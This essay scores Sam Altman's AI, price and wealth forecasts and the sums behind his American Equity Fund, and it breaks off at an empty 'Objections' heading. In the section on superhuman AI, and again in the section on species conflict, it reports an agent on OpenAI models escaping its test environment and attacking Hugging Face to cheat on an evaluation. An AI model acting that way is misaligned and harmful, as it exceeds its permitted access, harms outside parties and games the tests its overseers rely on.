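# Sam Altman's forecasts in "The Merge" and "Moore's Law for Everything", and his turn to universal basic compute

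## "The Merge" (2017): what Altman predicted and what has happened

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. He co-founded it in 2015 while running the start-up incubator Y Combinator, and became its chief executive in 2019. He has held the post since, except for a few days in November 2023 after the board dismissed him. He also personally invests in start-ups, including ones working on nuclear fusion, extending human life and verifying identity online.

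Altman has published forecasts of what AI will do and three proposals for sharing the wealth it creates. In 2021 he proposed the American Equity Fund, which would tax large companies and private land each year and pay every adult citizen in dollars and shares. In 2024 he suggested universal basic compute, which would give everyone a share of an AI system's computing power to use, resell or donate. By 2026 he favoured collective ownership of compute or company shares.

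Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to everyone, with no conditions. A brain-computer interface reads signals from the brain or sends signals to it.

Old forecasts are easy to praise or mock in hindsight, so scoring them needs a fixed rule. A claim counts as a forecast only if some event could contradict it; otherwise it is too vague to score. Forecasts are rated as borne out, on course or not borne out. Undated claims such as "this is going to happen" are included because decades without progress would count against them, but they earn less credit when they come true because no particular year can refute them.

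### Has the merge begun?

In his 2017 blog post *The Merge*, Altman discussed a popular question in Silicon Valley, which is what year humans and machines will merge. He reported that most guesses fell between 2025 and 2075, but gave no date of his own. He argued that the merge is gradual and had already been going on for a few years. He wrote that phones tell people what to do and when, social media feeds determine their moods, search engines shape their opinions, and no single person understands the algorithms behind all this. People improve the AI, the AI changes people, and it also helps design the chips that the next AI will run on, a process he called co-evolution. He described himself as addicted to the internet and angrier than before, and expected "attention hacking" to become his generation's sugar epidemic.

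Altman used the term "merge" so broadly that it is hard to think of any event that could have shown the merge had not begun. He wrote that people might plug electrodes into their brains, or that "we could all just become really close friends with a chatbot". By the second description, anyone attached to a piece of software has started merging.

Other writers have since dated the start of the merge much earlier. *Humanity's Next Leap*, a sympathetic 2024 essay in Hyperdimensional, treats writing as an early fusion of tool and toolmaker. The philosopher Émile Torres, a hostile critic, goes back to the stone tools of *Homo habilis* in *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* (2026). The merge is too vague to score as a forecast if its start can be placed anywhere from two million years ago to shortly before 2017.

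In a reply published in December 2017, Alex Hudson denied that the merge had begun. Hudson pointed out that many of the ills on Altman's list were older than the technology, and that people had long blamed television for similar ones. Relying on a tool doesn't show that a merge has begun either. A laser measures a gap better than a tape does, but it is still a tool, and crows use tools too.

Hudson proposed a different sign, technical progress "with humans out of the loop", such as new materials, software that gets more performance from existing hardware, and manufacturing methods that design themselves. Hudson also noted that computers had barely changed the pace of mathematics. AI has since proved major open results in mathematics, so by one of Hudson's own measures something has clearly started. It may not be a merge, though, because machines that make discoveries without people are evidence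 that AI is overtaking humans, and Altman offered the merge as the alternative to being overtaken. Hudson's test can fail, which is an advantage over Altman's claim, but it mostly tests for the older idea of the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence improves too fast for anyone to predict what follows.

Altman's chatbot remark, made five years before ChatGPT existed, has held up better than the argument around it. ChatGPT has since reached 1.2 billion active users, adding 200 million in two months, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying users.

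It is much less certain how many of these people are friends with a chatbot. Torres cites a Common Sense Media study in which 72 percent of American teenagers use AI for companionship, a poll in which 28 percent of Americans report an intimate or romantic relationship with AI, and a figure of 30 million users for the companion app Replika. The first figure doesn't show how often the teenagers do this or how much it matters to them, and Torres does not name the pollster behind the second. Even so, the habit is plainly common. Altman wrote "could", so his remark describes a possibility rather than a forecast and is not graded here. It was still a good guess about what people would want from software.

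### The three technologies Altman called certain

Altman was most certain about his predictions for technology. He wrote that superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and brain-computer interfaces would all happen unless humanity destroys itself first.

Altman's prediction of superhuman AI is on course. AI now outperforms people at some demanding intellectual work, and Altman thinks it has already passed the threshold. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he told a podcast in July 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). Days earlier, an agent running on two OpenAI models had broken out of its test environment, reached the internet and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an internal evaluation. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, was unconvinced that this amounted to a singularity, because the models were still pursuing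 a task that people had set and OpenAI could still shut them down. His objection concerns the models' independence more than their ability, which was the subject of Altman's 2017 claim.

Genetic enhancement has progressed far less. In November 2018, a year after the post, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in the hope of making them resistant to HIV. The embryos were healthy, so the edit was closer to enhancement than to treatment. Scientists around the world condemned it, and a Chinese court sent He to prison. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Altman and his husband, Oliver Mulherin, had backed Preventive, a San Francisco start-up that researches embryo editing. The company's stated aim is to prevent inherited disease, which is not what most people mean by enhancement. This is weak evidence for Altman's claim,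 which is on course only in the sense that the technique exists and investors are funding it.

Brain-computer interfaces raise a different difficulty, since they were already in use when Altman wrote. Xing, Zhang and Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, cite a count of 67 people who received implants in long-term trials between 1998 and 2023. Other counts use different definitions. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, a systematic review, found 80 users, and a broader review that Xing and colleagues also cite found 214 patients. Altman's claim was therefore a prediction only if he meant that implants would be widely used, or used in healthy people.

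On that reading, the number of people with implants is growing fast from almost nothing. 科技区角's *中国脑机接口植入患者人数已达120人* (2026) reports that about 120 people in China have had an implant for more than a month and still have it. It adds that this total combines several teams' patients and so isn't comparable with any single foreign company's. The same article gives ten patients for Synchron, an American company, as of November 2025. Neuralink has had more than 30 participants and now has permission from the US Food and Drug Administration for a pivotal trial, the late-stage study that could support an application to sell the device, Silverman reported in November 2026 in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*.

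Together these come to about 160 people. Even if older trials and smaller teams bring the world total to 300, there would be only one person with an implant for every four million people who use ChatGPT each week.

The implants' abilities are also modest compared with a "merge". Neuralink's device picks up brain activity linked to intended movement, and software turns it into commands for a computer. Vance's LIFE magazine feature, also titled *The Merge* like Altman's post, profiled the first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, who moves a cursor by thought. Silverman notes that the implant does not cure paralysis or restore natural speech.

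China approved the first invasive brain–computer interface for commercial sale, NEO, in March 2026, and surgeons had completed 14 commercial implantations by 5 December, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Brain–Computer Interface Sector Gains Momentum as 120 Patients Live With Implants*. NEO works with a powered glove. Its first commercial recipient, paralysed in a car accident ten years earlier, can now pick up objects and pour water, but he would like finer control of his fingers.

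A few patients have come closer to a merge than any phone user. Xing and colleagues describe a woman in Utrecht who used a fully implanted system at home for almost seven years. For more than three of those years, it was her only way to start communicating. Then control became unreliable, and she stopped using it seven and a half years after the operation, although nobody found a technical fault. The risks help to explain why only people with severe disabilities take part. In BrainGate, a long-running American trial, 14 participants had 68 device-related adverse events, six of them serious, over 12,203 days of follow-up. Altman's prediction had already come true in medicine before he made it, and it is on course for everyone else, though with a long way to go.

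Two of Altman's other claims are too vague to score. He wrote that the merge "probably cannot be stopped", because science eventually achieves whatever physics allows. The word "eventually" means that no ban or moratorium, however long, could disprove the claim. He also expected the merge sooner than most people think, because computing hardware and the number of people working on AI were both growing exponentially. That reasoning applies well enough to AI but much less to brain surgery, where progress depends on healing, trials and regulators. Without a fixed meaning for "merge", nobody can say whether it came early.

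### Merge Labs

Altman has since co-founded Merge Labs, a company pursuing the literal version of the idea. It came out of secrecy on 15 January 2026, and OpenAI announced the same day that it was joining the first funding round. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes brain-computer interfaces as a natural way for anyone to interact with AI, and says the two companies will work together on scientific AI models. It lists six co-founders: the researchers Mikhail Shapiro, Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman, and the entrepreneurs Alex Blania, Sandro Herbig and Altman, who is included "in a personal capacity".

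Altman runs OpenAI, the investor, and co-founded Merge Labs, the company receiving the money. Padmanabhan (2026), in *OpenAI backs Sam Altman’s brain-computer interface startup Merge Labs*, noted that OpenAI did not disclose the amount and described the deal as part of an "increasingly circular web" around OpenAI. The round totaled $252 million, and the other investors included Bain Capital and the games executive Gabe Newell, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*. That account draws on interviews with every founder except Altman, and its writer had introduced Altman to Norman in 2024, so it is well informed and friendly.

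In 2017 Altman imagined electrodes in the brain. Merge Labs proposes on its hiring page to connect with neurons "using molecules instead of electrodes". Electrodes pick up only the neurons near them, and the most ambitious current implants reach a few millimetres into the brain. Going deeper risks damage and scarring. Ultrasound can reach many centimetres down and still resolve detail of about a tenth of a millimetre. The founders want to put proteins into neurons so that ultrasound can detect the cells' activity more easily. They have not explained how they would get the proteins there. Core Memory presumes they would use a gene therapy, but says that no existing one spreads widely enough through the brain and that a dose for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

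The company will begin with trials on patients, and Blania expects the work to take "many years". So even the people with the most reason to be optimistic about a device for the general public do not expect one soon. Their timetable is better evidence about the literal merge than anything in the 2017 post.

### Two species that both want to rule

Altman thought a merge was probably the best case because humans and AI would otherwise come into conflict. He argued that two species will clash if they want the same thing and only one can have it, and that humans and AI would both want to be the dominant species on this planet and beyond. His solution was for them to form one team whose members all care about each other's well-being. Otherwise, he thought, humanity may turn out to be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer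 and then hands over control) and fade away.

The claim is too vague to score because "best case" is a value judgement and the predicted conflict depends on an AI that wants dominance. But it can be assessed as an argument, and it has two weak points.

One premise of "The Merge" is that AI will want to dominate. Animals got their drives from evolution, but an AI's aims come from its training, and Altman gave no reason why training would produce a desire to dominate. The Hugging Face attack suggests that AI can cause harm for other reasons, since those models did real harm in pursuit of a better test result and showed no sign of wanting to rule. If AI can come into conflict with people without being their rival, such conflicts will continue even if the rivalry ends.

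The other weak point is that Altman uses "merge" in two senses. His claim that the merge has begun relies on a weak sense, in which phones and chatbots count. Ending a struggle between species would require a much stronger sense, in which humans and AI come to share their aims or even their bodies. Someone can be fond of a chatbot without merging with it in that stronger sense. Altman's own complaint that phones "control us" also suggests a relationship of control rather than mutual care.

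His critics take "merge" in the strong sense and ask what would be left of humanity. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* reasonably doubts that becoming best friends with a chatbot is a merge at all. It argues that an artificial superintelligence cannot turn into a biological human, so humans would have to become digital. Since digital minds would not be *Homo sapiens*, it concludes that Altman's good outcome would end the species, as his bad one would. The evidence that he has something like this in mind comes mostly from outside the 2017 post. In a 2016 interview with The New Yorker, he called uploading brains to the cloud the "full-on-crazy version" of the merge and said he would love it. In 2018 he signed up with Nectome, a start-up that hopes to make a person's brain available for digitising after death.

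Torres makes much the same argument in The Nation, and also asks who would own the computers that digital minds run on and whether billionaires would let everyone else in. Torres finds the weak merge itself alarming too. Two-thirds of Torres's 350 students raised their hands when asked whether they knew of a classmate who had used a chatbot to generate an entire assignment. For students who use chatbots this way, Torres compares suddenly losing AI to a reversible brain injury.

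The critics are right that uploading everyone would end the human species as biology defines it, but they disagree with Altman about whether the people would survive. A merge could end the species without killing anyone if a person survives being uploaded, but everyone would die if the upload is only a copy. Neither article argues this point at length.

Both also overstate what Altman has said. They attribute to him the view that AI will enslave people who decline to merge. In 2016 he said that without a merge "we enslave the AI or it enslaves us", which leaves open which side would win and does not mention people who opt out while others merge. In the 2017 post he asks for a team whose members care about one another, which does not obviously require anyone to give up a body.

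Altman's later statements leave it unclear which sense of "merge" he intends. In his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity" he wrote that "the merge happens slowly". In a 2026 New Yorker article, quoted by Truthdig, he defined winning as a future in which "people crazy uplevel". On 1 May 2026 he posted that OpenAI wants to build "tools to augment and elevate people" and "not entities to replace them". Torres reads this post as reassurance for a public worried about layoffs, and says it contradicts everything Altman had said before. That is partly unfair, because Altman also treated replacement as the outcome to avoid in his 2017 post, and a brain interface from Merge Labs would fit the word "augment".

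The larger change is in Altman's view of what AI is. In 2017 he described it as a second species that would want to rule, but the May 2026 post describes it as a tool, which has no desires. If the later description is correct, the conflict that made a merge necessary never arises, and Altman no longer has his original reason for calling the merge the best case.

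## "Moore's Law for Everything" (2021): the forecasts for AI and prices, scored

After writing about AI's effect on people in "The Merge", Altman forecast its effects on work, prices and wealth in "Moore's Law for Everything", published on 16 March 2021. He put dates on some of these forecasts, which makes them easier to score than his forecast of a merge.

### From cheap labour to cheap goods

Altman argued that software that can think and learn would do more and more of the work people now do. Once it was powerful enough to join the workforce, the price of many kinds of labour would fall toward zero. Goods and services would become cheap too, because labour is the main cost at many levels of the supply chain. Power would move from workers to owners, and most wealth would end up in companies, especially those that use AI, and in land, which has a fixed supply. Altman expected all this to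 speed up as smart machines helped to build smarter ones. He thought most people would end up worse off unless policy changed, so he proposed the American Equity Fund.

Altman gives the example of a house that robots build on land you already own, using solar power and materials they mine and refine on site. Building it would cost little more than renting the robots, and the rent would also be low if other robots had made them.

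Altman named the idea after a trend in computer chips. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed in 1965 that the number of components engineers could economically fit on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed the interval to two years. Altman used the popular version, in which chips become twice as powerful for the same price about every two years, so the price of a given amount of computing halves. He asked readers to imagine the prices of housing, education, food, clothing and everything else halving at that rate for decades.

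Chips followed Moore's Law largely because engineers kept making transistors smaller. Nobody can shrink a house or a meal that way, so their prices would have to fall for another reason, and cheap labour alone isn't enough. Even free labour would cut a price only by the share that pays for labour. If labour, including suppliers' labour, accounts for 60 percent of a chair's price, free labour would cut the price by 60 percent, a little more than one halving, and the price would then stop falling. Halving every two years for 20 years means ten halvings, which would leave about a tenth of one percent of the original price. For that to happen, the amounts that go to materials, energy, land and profit would also have to almost vanish.

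The house example assumes away some of these costs, including the land. People who can't afford a home often can't afford the plot either, and robots can't make more land in the places where people want to live. In "Three Observations", a February 2025 post, Altman expected the price of many goods to fall dramatically but thought the price of land might rise even more dramatically. That is hard to reconcile with putting housing first on a list of things that halve in price every two years.

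### The timetable for AI

Altman wrote that within five years, computer programs that can think would read legal documents and give medical advice. The forecast came true years before its March 2026 deadline. Anyone with a ChatGPT account has long been able to paste in a contract or describe a symptom and get a sensible answer. But the forecast was easy to meet, because contract-review software and online symptom checkers already existed in 2021, and Altman did not say how good the reading or the advice would be.

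Accuracy was patchier during those five years. Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), and found that each gave false or unsupported answers between 17 and 33 percent of the time. Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025). On their own, the chatbots named a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases. People who used the same chatbots did so in fewer than 35 percent, no better than people who used their usual methods. Both studies tested models that have since been replaced by much stronger ones. The Oxford result is still a useful warning, because the models could identify the conditions but people failed to get that information from them.

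Altman forecast that AI would do assembly-line work by 2031. Robots have welded cars since the 1960s, so this forecast too must be about machines that can think, not arms that repeat a programmed movement. A few such machines are at work. Figure, an American robot maker, reported in November 2025 that its humanoid robots had spent 11 months loading sheet-metal parts at a BMW plant in South Carolina, though that is only one task in one factory. When Altman appeared on the podcast of the venture capital firm a16z in December 2026, one topic was whether robots were about to have their "ChatGPT moment", according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜，下一代AI将发明过去无法发明的东西* (2026). The forecast is on course, with more than four years left. In the same sentence as the assembly-line forecast, Altman wrote that AI would "maybe" provide companions by 2031, and plenty of people already use chatbots that way.

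He was most wrong about the timing of scientific discovery by AI, which he placed in the decades after 2031. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed in 1946, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. In October OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how long some logic problems take to solve. Many other results in computer science had relied on it. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow described the computer-checked proof in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Around the start of December, Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in existing cryptography, as 凤凰网 reported.

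So AI was making discoveries about five years before the earliest date Altman's wording allows. He was right about what AI would do but too cautious about when. Mathematics is a favourable case because a proof needs no laboratory and a computer can check it. Discoveries that depend on clinical trials or new instruments will come more slowly.

Altman also got the order wrong. He had forecast that AI would do factory work before it made scientific discoveries, but it made discoveries while robots were still learning to load parts. He had noticed the problem by April 2022, when OpenAI released the image generator DALL·E 2. He recalled that people had once expected AI to affect physical work first, then thinking, and creative work last if at all. "It now looks like it's going to go in the opposite order," he wrote.

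### What happened to prices

The price claim begins "Imagine a world" and has no start date, so it is too vague to score as a forecast. But since Altman also called it a rallying cry for people who can't afford what they want, and said technology could deliver it, it is still worth checking how far away that world is.

If prices halve every two years, the fraction of the original price left after *t* years is ½ raised to the power *t*/2. March 2021 to December 2026 is about 5.7 years, or 2.9 halvings, so something that cost $100 when Altman published the essay would now cost about $14.

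The latest official US figures are in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026), which runs to October 2026. The table compares them with the bureau's March 2021 indexes. The education figures come from FRED's *Personal consumption expenditures* (2026), an annual series that ends in 2025.

| Category | Actual price change | Change if prices had halved every two years |
|---|---|---|
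| Housing (shelter) | +31% | −86% |
| Food | +30% | −86% |
| Clothing | +15% | −86% |
| Medical care services | +15% | −86% |
| Education services, 2021 to 2025 | +10% | −75% |
| All items | +27% | −86% |

Prices rose in every category. Shelter and food, which make up almost half of the basket, rose faster than prices overall. Clothing and medical services became about 10 percent cheaper relative to the whole basket, but there is little reason to credit AI. Prices for doctors' services rose by only 8 percent, compared with 29 percent for hospital services. Government programmes and insurers set many of those fees and have been holding down payments to doctors since long before chatbots existed, so the gap is weak evidence that free medical advice from chatbots kept doctors' prices down.

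Prices have not followed the forecast even if it is counted from January 2025 instead of 2021. Altman might argue for the later start, because he forecast that the price of labour would fall once AI "joins the workforce", and in January 2025 he wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. Counted from then, prices should have fallen by about 45 percent by October 2026, but they were still rising, by 0.6 percent in September and 0.4 percent in October.

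AI is making some things more expensive. The market researcher IDC expects the average price of a smartphone to rise by about 29 percent because data centres are buying up memory chips, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (December 2026). Supply agreements and AI orders now take about half of the world's memory capacity. Altman had used consumer electronics as his example of goods that technology had already made cheaper. Electricity, which AI also uses in bulk, costs 42 percent more than in March 2021, although the price index doesn't show how much of the increase is due to data centres.

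### The price that did collapse

The price of AI has fallen much faster than Altman's rule of halving every two years. In "Three Observations", Altman estimated that the price of a given level of AI ability falls about tenfold every 12 months, which means it halves roughly every three and a half months.

His supporting example is wrong, or at least mislabelled. He wrote that the price per token, the unit of text by which companies charge for AI, fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. At launch, GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, while GPT-4o cost $5 and $15, so the price fell sixfold for input and fourfold for output. The 150-fold figure fits GPT-4o mini, a smaller model that OpenAI released in July 2024 at 15 cents and 60 cents, 200 and 100 times lower than GPT-4's prices.

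Other evidence supports the tenfold rule. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell 13-fold a year. In early 2025 it cost about 30 cents a question to score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The price falls about 75-fold a year just after AI reaches a new level, but less than fivefold a year two years later.

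Prices may be falling faster than costs because investors are covering AI companies' losses, as Nils Lehr, a reader of the article, pointed out. Competition also pushes prices down. In July 2026 Altman signalled a 75 percent cut in the price of OpenAI's flagship software to win back customers from Anthropic's Claude and cheap Chinese models (Chang 2026, *Sam Altman signals OpenAI price war*).

Cheap AI hasn't made anything else cheap, and another reader, Mira, gave part of the reason in a comment on the same article. The price of a correct test answer excludes the cost of retries, of checking and of the person who has to approve the work before anyone relies on it. Those costs are mostly labour and probably fall much more slowly. A house also needs timber, a plot of land and a building permit, and cheaper tokens do little to lower the cost of any of those.

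### The price of labour

By Altman's reasoning, wages should fall before the price of goods does. The studies published in 2026 mostly measure jobs rather than pay, and they find at most a small early effect. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, with no discernible drop in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially, and youth hiring there had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. None of these findings resembles the price of labor falling toward zero. Altman's forecast has not been borne out so far, though it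 can't be called refuted, because it was conditional on "sufficiently powerful" AI.

Altman told a Commonwealth Bank of Australia conference in May 2026 that he had expected many more white-collar jobs to have gone by then and was "delighted to be wrong" (Small, 2026, *Sam Altman Warned AI Could Lead to a ‘Jobs Apocalypse’*). What helped to change his mind was letting AI answer his Slack messages and emails under the label "Sam's AI", then finding himself pulling back from it. According to TechRadar's *'I'm delighted to be wrong about this'*, he thought OpenAI had been "roughly right" about the technology but his intuitions about jobs were "just off", and both judgments also fit the 2021 essay.

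### Altman's revisions

Altman has brought his dates for the technology forward. In "The Gentle Singularity", from June 2025, he wrote that 2026 would likely bring systems that could work out "novel insights", and that 2027 might bring robots able to do tasks in the real world. This moved his forecast for discovery from some time after 2031 to 2026, and put it ahead of robots. The 2026 forecast has been borne out.

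He kept the economic forecast and added detail about how it might happen. People would build the first million humanoid robots, which would then run the whole supply chain, from mining to factories, and build more robots. As robots took over building data centres, the cost of intelligence would approach the cost of electricity. He expected whole classes of jobs to disappear, but he also expected people to find new things to do. He gave no date for cheaper housing or food.

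By August 2026 Altman was more cautious about the economy. In an interview with the podcaster David Senra, released on 23 August as "Sam Altman on Building OpenAI & Betting on the Impossible", he said he had been wrong about a few things. One was the economy, which "just has so much inertia", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Admits It’s Going to Take a Long Time*. He said people keep buying from the same companies and using their tools in the same way. He was grateful for this because he thought it would make the change smoother, but he concluded that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines".

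Some coverage made this sound like a broader admission. The headline of 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese translation of the interview, has him saying that "we" overestimated how fast AI would change the world. In the passage itself, he is talking about business. He had expected GPT-4 to upend the software industry soon after its release in 2023, and it didn't. He did not retract any forecasts about what AI would be able to do. The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment* pointed out that he also didn't say how wrong the timelines were or which of OpenAI's forecasts he now considered wrong.

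Altman's best evidence for inertia was that he has Codex, OpenAI's agent for computer work, and still scrolls through his inbox looking for the least painful message to open. He blamed the product more than the users, and compared today's AI to smartphones before the iPhone, when most of the parts existed but nobody had put them together well. If the head of OpenAI hasn't changed how he does his email, it is not surprising that builders and farmers haven't passed on any savings. The 2021 essay goes straight from powerful AI to cheap labour, without allowing for this delay.

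Altman was less cautious about the technology. According to 凤凰网, he said on the a16z podcast in December, "We are on the eve of the singularity," although in July he had said we were already in it. He expected the next generation of models to invent things people could not have invented before, from new chips to perhaps a space elevator. The conversation also covered AI as a cause of large-scale deflation, the idea behind the 2021 essay.

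Other forecasters have mostly made the opposite mistake and underestimated AI. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts. He found that the public and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) had underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's period starts long after Altman's essay, so his results can't show how good the essay was. But they complicate what Altman told Senra about inertia. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Customers were buying AI faster than superforecasters had expected, even though many had not yet changed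 how they worked.

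## The American Equity Fund: how it would work, its sums and the cash trial

In his 2021 essay, Altman forecast that wealth would become concentrated and proposed making every adult American an owner in response. He offered the plan as a "conversation starter", but he specified its tax rates, its timetable and a payment of about $13,500 a year for every adult in enough detail to check.

### How the fund would work

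The plan grew out of Altman's blog post *American Equity* of 27 November 2017, which Quartz covered at the time in *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman is proposing giving every US citizen a share*. Altman wanted every adult citizen to receive a yearly share of US GDP. The payments would start at a few hundred dollars and grow to between 10 and 20 percent of GDP by the time GDP per person had doubled. He admitted this would need a lot of new money. In a footnote, he suggested taxing capital and labour at the same rates and perhaps replacing some existing aid programmes, but he didn't name a tax that would pay for the plan.

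Altman (2021) proposed financing the American Equity Fund with two taxes. Each year, every company above a certain value would give the fund new shares worth 2.5 percent of its market value. Owners of private land would pay 2.5 percent of the land's value in dollars. The fund would distribute the shares and dollars to all citizens over 18.

Companies would not need cash, but their existing shareholders would still pay, because every new share would dilute their stakes. At the full rate, investors who owned all of a company at the start would own about 78 percent of it after ten years and half after about 28 years.

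The idea for the land tax comes from Henry George, an American political economist of the late 1800s. A plot becomes valuable largely because of the employers, transport and restaurants around it, which the landowner didn't create. Altman concluded that it is fair for the owner to share the gain with the society that created it.

Altman proposed banning people from selling, pledging or borrowing against future payments, since poorer people might otherwise trade away a lifetime of income for a lump sum. A constitutional amendment would limit the tax rates so that voters couldn't keep awarding themselves more money. The rates would rise gradually, reaching 2.5 percent only once GDP had grown by 50 percent from its level when the law passed.

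The ban covers only future payments. Nothing in the essay stops people from selling shares they already have, which matters because Altman's case for the fund depends on people feeling like owners. He defended that case at a 2022 seminar, published by GovAI as *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI*. If Amazon's share price jumps, he said, someone given $3,000 in cash will resent Jeff Bezos for getting richer, while someone given an Amazon share will be delighted. William Gale, a tax economist at the Brookings Institution, thought the choice would make little difference at first but might matter over ten or twenty years, because he expected people to save shares more readily than cash.

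### Where the $13,500 comes from

Altman put the value of US companies at $50 trillion and private land at $30 trillion. He assumed that both would double in ten years, for a total of $160 trillion. He then cut that by 15 percent, to $136 trillion, because the tax would make these assets less attractive to own. A 2.5 percent tax on that amount would raise $3.4 trillion a year, or $13,600 for each of 250 million adults. Altman gave the figure as about $13,500.

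Only about $5,100 of this would be cash. The other $8,500 would come as shares, which anyone who needed the money for rent would have to sell. The estimate also assumes that every company is taxed, but the plan exempts smaller ones, so the true payment would be somewhat lower.

The $13,500 is in 2031 dollars, and Altman counted on falling prices to make it buy more. Prices have risen instead, so $13,500 now buys what about $10,600 bought when he wrote.

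### Are the assumptions on course?

Doubling in ten years takes growth of about 7.2 percent a year, and company values are on course. US-listed shares were worth roughly $70 trillion at the end of 2025, about where steady growth from $50 trillion would have put them. By then the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had risen 73 percent since Altman published the essay, while a doubling required only 39 percent. The index's larger rise suggests that the $50 trillion estimate was too high to begin with.

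Land is harder to track because no agency regularly publishes a value for all private land in the US. House prices, which include the value of the building, rose by about a third between March 2021 and the end of 2025. If land prices rose at the same rate, the land Altman valued at $30 trillion was worth about $40 trillion by then, slightly less than his forecast implied.

When the full tax rates would begin depends on GDP, but Altman did not say whether he meant nominal GDP, which includes inflation, or real GDP, which doesn't. He remarked that the economy had taken 13 years to grow 50 percent to its 2019 level, which fits nominal GDP. Real GDP had taken about 20 years to grow that much.

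The two measures now give very different start dates. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA, 2026) reported a current-account deficit of $190.7 billion for the last quarter of 2025, or 2.4 percent of nominal GDP. That implies an economy of about $32 trillion a year, roughly 40 percent larger than in early 2021. Nominal GDP then grew at an annual rate of 8.0 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to BEA's second estimate. If Congress had passed the law in March 2021, the full rates would begin around early 2027.

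Much of that growth was inflation. Real GDP rose by only about 17 percent from early 2021 through the third quarter of 2026, and at that average pace a real increase of 50 percent would take until about 2035. Altman expected growth to become "extremely rapid" once AI started to arrive. In the third quarter of 2026, real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). That is good for a rich country but not extremely rapid, and growth three quarters earlier was just 0.5 percent, according to BEA's *GDP Price Index* (2026).

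### The tax would cut prices by more than 15 percent

Altman called a 15 percent fall in asset values "a reasonable assumption" and gave no working for it. The check below is a new calculation, which neither he nor his critics published. It uses the standard present-value formula, in which an asset is worth the income it will produce, discounted for the wait:

price = income / (r − g + t)

Here *r* is the yearly return that investors require, *g* is the yearly growth of the income and *t* is the yearly tax on the asset's value. Without the tax, the price is income / (r − g). The tax therefore cuts the price by t / (r − g + t).

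If *r* − *g* is 4 percent, a plot of land that earns $4,000 a year in rent sells for $100,000 without the tax. With a 2.5 percent tax, a buyer will pay only about $61,500, because the tax takes $1,540 of the rent and the remaining $2,460 is 4 percent of the price. The same reasoning applies to a company, except that its owners pay it through dilution.

| *r* − *g* | Fall in asset values | Yearly payment per adult |
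|---|---|---|
| 3% | 45% | $8,700 |
| 4% | 38% | $9,800 |
| 6% | 29% | $11,300 |
| 14% | 15% | $13,600 |

Altman's 15 percent fall in asset values requires *r* − *g* to be about 14 percent, meaning investors would pay only about seven dollars for each dollar of yearly income. American shares and land cost far more than that. If *r* − *g* is a more realistic 4 percent, the payment drops to about $9,800. If the fund paid out today at the full rate, with companies worth roughly $70 trillion and land $40 trillion, each adult would get about $9,400 after a 15 percent fall and $6,800 after a 38 percent fall.

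Introducing the tax gradually doesn't correct the figure. It would soften the initial drop in prices, since buyers care less about a tax that is years away, but they would be allowing for all of it by the time the full rate applied. Cutting other taxes would help more, because a company that pays less tax on its profits is worth more. Altman thought the fund might eventually replace most other taxes, but the government would then need another way to pay for what those taxes now fund.

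Altman also wrote that asset values would recover from the fall in only a few years. At his growth rate, recovery would take a little over two years after a 15 percent fall and seven years after a 38 percent fall.

The plan could still work despite these problems. Nearly $10,000 a year for every adult would be a very large transfer, and lower land prices would help people who want to buy a home. But existing owners would lose more than twice as much as Altman told them to expect, and they are the people most able to stop the law.

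### Objections

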